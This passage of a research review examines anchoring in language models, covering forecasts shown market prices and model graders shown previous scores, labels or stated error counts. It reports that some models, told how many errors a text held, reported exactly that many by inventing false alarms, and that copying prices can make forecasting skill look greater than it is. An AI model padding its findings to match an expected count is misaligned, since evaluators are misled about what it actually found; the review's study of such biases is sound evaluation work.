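This loss would not have occurred if the models had moved every forecast the same share of the way to the price. In the first example, a model that gives the price a weight of 0.8 moves from 0.40 to 0.64, which is 0.06 below the price of 0.70. If the weight is 0.8 on every question, software can recover each original forecast by multiplying the remaining gap by five and subtracting the result from the price, as in 0.70 − 5 × 0.06 = 0.40. The models must therefore have responded unevenly, for example by copying the external forecast on some questions where their own view would have corrected it, which no single multiplier can undo.

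### Forecasts of quantities

For a future quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, a forecaster can give quantiles instead of one probability, and these can also be derived from market prices. If contracts that pay $1 when inflation is above 2%, 3% and 4% cost 90, 50 and 10 cents, the market's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 2%, 3% and 4%. A prompt that gives only the median leaves out the market's uncertainty.

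A published consensus forecast is a similar anchor, and it should affect the width of the interval as well as its centre. For a reader whose errors are bell-shaped and independent of the consensus forecast's errors,

new width = √(1 − weight) × old width

Suppose a model's median for inflation is 3.0% and its 80% interval runs from 2.0% to 4.0%. The prompt then adds a consensus forecast of 3.4%, and the median rises to 3.3%. The weight on the consensus is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the interval should shrink by half, to between 2.8% and 3.8%. An interval from 3.1% to 3.5% would be too narrow for that weight. If the model and the economists behind the consensus rely on the same news, their errors overlap and the interval should shrink less than the formula implies.

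The formula preserves any overprecision in the original interval, a problem Qin and Andriushchenko found in models' forecasts. A consensus figure could make the overprecision worse if the model narrows its interval more than the new information justifies. Conformal recalibration on questions with similar consensus figures could correct the interval widths.

ForecastBench turns quantities into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a share price or a temperature will be higher on a later date than it is now. These questions have no market price, so Murphy instead gave the model the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" and told it to start from that. Always predicting that share would have scored 58.3 on the Brier index, where higher is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro without search scored about six points lower, with 52.0 when it did not see the share and 51.9 when it did.

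The full system scored 61.8 without the figure and 61.9 with it. It could already look up past values of most of the quantities, which are more informative than an average over similar questions. The crowd's forecasts of events helped far more, probably because they contained information the system could not easily find.

### Scores earned with the price in view

When the prompt includes the market price, a model's score does not measure independent forecasting skill, because much of its accuracy could have come from the traders. On Murphy's market questions, five systems with access to the crowd's forecast had Brier indices between 79.5 and 83.8. Copying the crowd's forecast every time would have scored 81.5, which is better than three of the five systems, though none of the five differed reliably from that score.

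The crowd signal also makes differences between systems look smaller. Without it, Murphy's full system had an average Brier score 0.051 better than the model without search, but with it the gap was only 0.024. ForecastBench's adjusted score doesn't solve this. It subtracts the crowd's squared error on each market question to allow for difficulty, but a system that copies the crowd still gets the crowd's average score.

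Results are very different when the prompt leaves out the market price. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216, so the models had some skill of their own, but not much. Claude Opus 4.6 also did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1, a difference that access to prices could easily have hidden.

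Comparing forecasts from a model without search to today's market price is unfair, because the price reflects news from after the model's training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) instead used the market price at each model's training cutoff. The 15 models, which had no search, were still substantially less accurate than the market.

Even when the prompt omits the market price, some of a model's accuracy may come from sources other than its own forecasting. Some outcomes may be in the training data, which favours models with later cutoffs. In Douven's study, the advantage of large commercial models over small local ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% when the test used only questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. A model with web search may also find the price or the outcome, so Murphy's system blocked market websites and filtered out pages with later information.

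A model that forecasts less accurately than the market can still be useful to someone who already has the price. The models tested by Tiwari and colleagues were much less accurate than the external forecasts and still improved them. To measure both the model's independent skill and its usefulness alongside the price, an evaluator can collect its forecast without the price, score it, and then test whether blending it with the price is more accurate than the price alone on new questions.

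## Earlier scores and stated counts in model-graded evaluations

Researchers and companies often use language models to grade essays, benchmark answers and drafts written by other models. The grading prompt may include a number that looks like an answer, such as the previous score, an expected number of errors or the mark the model has just given on another criterion. In experiments from 2026, most models gave lower marks when the prompt included a low previous score. Some models that were told how many errors a text contained reported almost exactly that many, even when they had to invent some.

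A previous score can be evidence about the quality of the work, just as a market price is evidence about how likely an event is. But people usually want a second score as an independent check, and it isn't independent if it partly repeats the first.

### A previous score in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight models as graders. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 competent but unexceptional answers, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The graders scored these answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three conditions:

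| Condition | What the prompt contained besides the task, the answer and the scoring guide |
|---|---|
| No metadata | Nothing |
| Revision label | A note that the answer was a revision |
| Full metadata | The revision note, an attempt number and a previous score |

The previous score was a random number from 0 to 3.99, but the prompt presented it as genuine. It was always below the pass mark because the experiment imitated a workflow that sends only failed answers back for revision. Each model graded each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly the software picks tokens. Of the 192,000 total calls, 185,271 gave a usable score.

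The table compares full metadata with no metadata.

| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
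| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie entirely below zero, two of them only just. The intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of answers, and there were only 20 answers, however many times each model graded them. The average drop was 0.05 points for code review and 0.28 to 0.34 points for the other kinds of work.

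### How much of the drop comes from the number

The main comparison can't show that the previous score caused the drop, because the full condition also added a revision label and an attempt number. Comparing the full condition with the revision-label condition doesn't isolate the score either, because the attempt number and layout still differ. A model might give an answer a lower score because it is labeled as a fourth attempt.

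Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these parts would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number. It could keep the layout, revision label and attempt number, for example, but replace "Prior score: 2.7" with "Queue time: 2.7 seconds". If the marks fell just as far, the drop would not depend on the number being a score. Testing previous scores above the answer's usual mark would also help, because an anchor should then raise the marks, while a general penalty for resubmitted work should still lower them.

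A smaller test varied only the previous score. GPT-4.1 graded one summary with previous scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, always on the second attempt. Its mark rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score, an anchoring index of 0.27. With a usual mark of 4.25 and an average previous score of 2.48, anchoring of that size would lower the mark by 0.47. The actual drop was 0.43, so the previous score could explain the whole drop for this summary.

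The same test included two possible remedies:

| Added instruction | Mark without metadata | Mark with full metadata | Drop | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Analyse each criterion before scoring | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard previous scores and other metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning to disregard the metadata, the size of the previous score no longer mattered, but something else about the metadata still lowered the mark. An evaluator who compared only high and low previous scores would have wrongly concluded that the warning had solved the problem.

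Earlier labels also have this effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 441 messages that an older model had sorted into three classes in a system for checking messaging campaigns. Of the 222 messages the older model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when it did not see the old label and 25 when the full metadata included it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without metadata, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%) when given the metadata. With the warning, it switched on 7 of 163, and overall accuracy on these messages was the same with and without the metadata.

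This doesn't show that revealing old labels does harm overall, because in ordinary use those 219 messages would come with correct labels, which might help. If correct labels raised GPT-4.1's score on these messages from 167 to 190, that would offset the 23 lost corrections.

### A stated number of errors

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested what happens when a proofreading prompt states how many errors to find. The test set, ErrorBench, comes from CoNLL-2014, a collection of essays by learners of English in which annotators have marked the errors. Yang cut the essays into four-sentence passages and sampled 143 with three to seven errors each. Twenty of these ran from one essay into the next, and removing them left 123.

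Six models listed the errors in each passage and gave a total. One prompt asked whether the text had any errors, and another said it had some. The other three said it had "exactly" a certain number, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

Yang's count score compares only the totals:

count score = 2 × the smaller of the two totals / (errors reported + real errors)

To measure whether the models had found the right errors, Yang matched their descriptions to the annotators' corrections and calculated F0.5, which penalises false alarms more than missed errors:

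F0.5 = 1.25 × correct reports / (errors reported + 0.25 × real errors)

Suppose a passage has five errors. Without a stated number, a model reports three, of which two are correct. When the prompt gives the number, the model reports five, but still only two are correct.

| | Reported | Correct | Count score | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No number stated | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Prompt says five | 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

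The count score becomes perfect because the prompt has supplied the total. The model has found nothing new and has added two false alarms.

The table shows the results from ErrorBench. The anchoring index compares the totals that each model reported after the low and high numbers.

| Model | Anchoring index | Count score, no number | Count score, true number | F0.5, no number | F0.5, true number | F0.5, number two too low |
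|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many when the prompt gave no number, but when the prompt gave a number that was two too high, it reported exactly that number for every passage. Giving it the true number raised its count score from 0.58 to 0.99 but left its F0.5 unchanged. Sonnet 4.6, however, identified errors better when given the true number. The Gemini models' counts hardly changed with the number in the prompt, but they were too low under every prompt, so this isn't clear evidence that the models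 resist anchoring.

All six models had their best F0.5 when the stated number of errors was too low, probably because they listed only those they detected with the most confidence. Their count scores were higher with the true number, so an evaluator relying on those scores would have preferred that prompt despite its lower F0.5.

Matching short descriptions to corrections is imprecise, so Yang also asked for corrected versions of 83 passages and compared the edits. Stating the true number raised the count score by an average of 0.22 and F0.5 by 0.04.

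One passage contained four errors, including "theirselves". When the prompt gave no number, GPT-4o found only "theirselves". When told there were six errors, it found "theirselves" again and added five false alarms, four of them about spaces before punctuation. Yang acknowledges that the model may have been following the instruction rather than anchoring, because a prompt that says there are exactly six errors and asks for all of them in effect asks for six. The count score is misleading either way. The problem can also arise in real evaluations, such as MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a competition on medical notes. Each note had at most one error, and the prompt for the GPT-4 baseline said so.

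### Marks on other criteria

A grader that scores several criteria in one reply writes each score with the earlier ones in its context. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence and then for consistency with the source. The two scores correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. The first score may have influenced the second, but a general impression of the summary could also have raised or lowered both.

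Scoring each criterion in a separate call can test whether earlier marks affect later ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo, the correlation between marks on different criteria that remains after accounting for the overall quality of the work. Six inexpensive models graded Brazilian school essays on five criteria. Separate calls lowered the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and reduced it in five of the six models. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that about half the halo came from sharing a call. The rest can't come from earlier marks, since the model no longer saw any. Trained human raters also show halo, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models showed more.

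Judging a criterion alongside others can change the verdict even when it is a simple yes or no. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B checked medical answers against up to ten criteria, either separately or all together. The two methods gave the same verdict 89% of the time. All the verdicts on an answer matched in only 36% of cases, which is about what scattered changes at that rate would produce with eight or nine criteria per answer. Random variation alone doesn't explain the changes, since repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

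Judging criteria separately does not always make verdicts more accurate. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts slightly more often when it judged the criteria separately (83.0% against 81.5%), but Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it judged them together (77.3% against 72.9%). Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three newer models both ways and reached the same main conclusions. Those conclusions concern how the models compare with cheaper decision models such as Jev, so they are only indirect evidence about halo.

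Earlier gradings of other people's work can also affect a mark. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 student reports, either in fresh calls or in one long conversation. The grades differed significantly. Of the reports that teaching assistants had graded low, fresh calls placed 41.7% in the bottom fifth, compared with 33.3% and 25.0% for two orders of the long conversation. These percentages probably represent 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12, so they are weak evidence that fresh calls are more accurate.

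### Writing a grading prompt

The experiments support leaving previous scores, earlier labels and expected error counts out of the grader's prompt. Leaving out the attempt number and revision label as well is a precaution, because Kapetanovic and colleagues compared only whole blocks of metadata. To check whether a revision is better than the original, a program can grade both versions in fresh calls and subtract one mark from the other. This keeps the old mark out of the prompt, but nobody has tested the procedure against showing the grader the old mark.

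A prompt for error detection should ask whether the text contains any errors. Merely saying that it did raised the error totals from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 0.6, but had no reliable effect on the other four models. The evaluator should then check which errors the model found. Yang tested only grammar, so applying this advice to code review or auditing is an inference.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that graders' scores changed with the order of the scoring guide, the labels for the scores and the reference answer. It recommends giving graders a reference answer that deserves full marks.

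Each piece of work should get a fresh call so that one student's mark doesn't depend on whose report came before, even if the gain in accuracy is uncertain. A separate call for each criterion makes most sense when someone will use the marks to find strengths and weaknesses. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found that judging all the criteria at once generally made four leading models less sensitive to conflicts between the criteria. If only the total matters, a joint call may be good enough, though this is an inference.

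When criteria have to share a call, the program can draw a new random order for each piece of work. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with the answer options and recorded the random seed so that others could reproduce the order. Over many pieces of work, random order stops the same criterion from always benefiting or suffering from its position, but any single mark still depends on the order drawn. For a mark that matters to one person, a better method is to average over balanced orders. With four criteria, four orders are enough:

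| Call | Order of criteria |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, A, C, B |

Each criterion appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others once. This is a standard experimental design, but none of these studies tested it on model graders. Scoring each criterion separately also takes four calls and keeps the marks from influencing one another, so balanced orders are mainly useful for criteria that the grader must consider together.

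If a previous score has to stay in the prompt, the evaluator can grade the same sample of work three times, with a low previous score, a high one and no metadata. The difference between the low and high versions measures how much the previous score shifts the grade. Comparing both with the version without metadata would reveal a general drop in grades, like the one that remained after GPT-4.1's warning.
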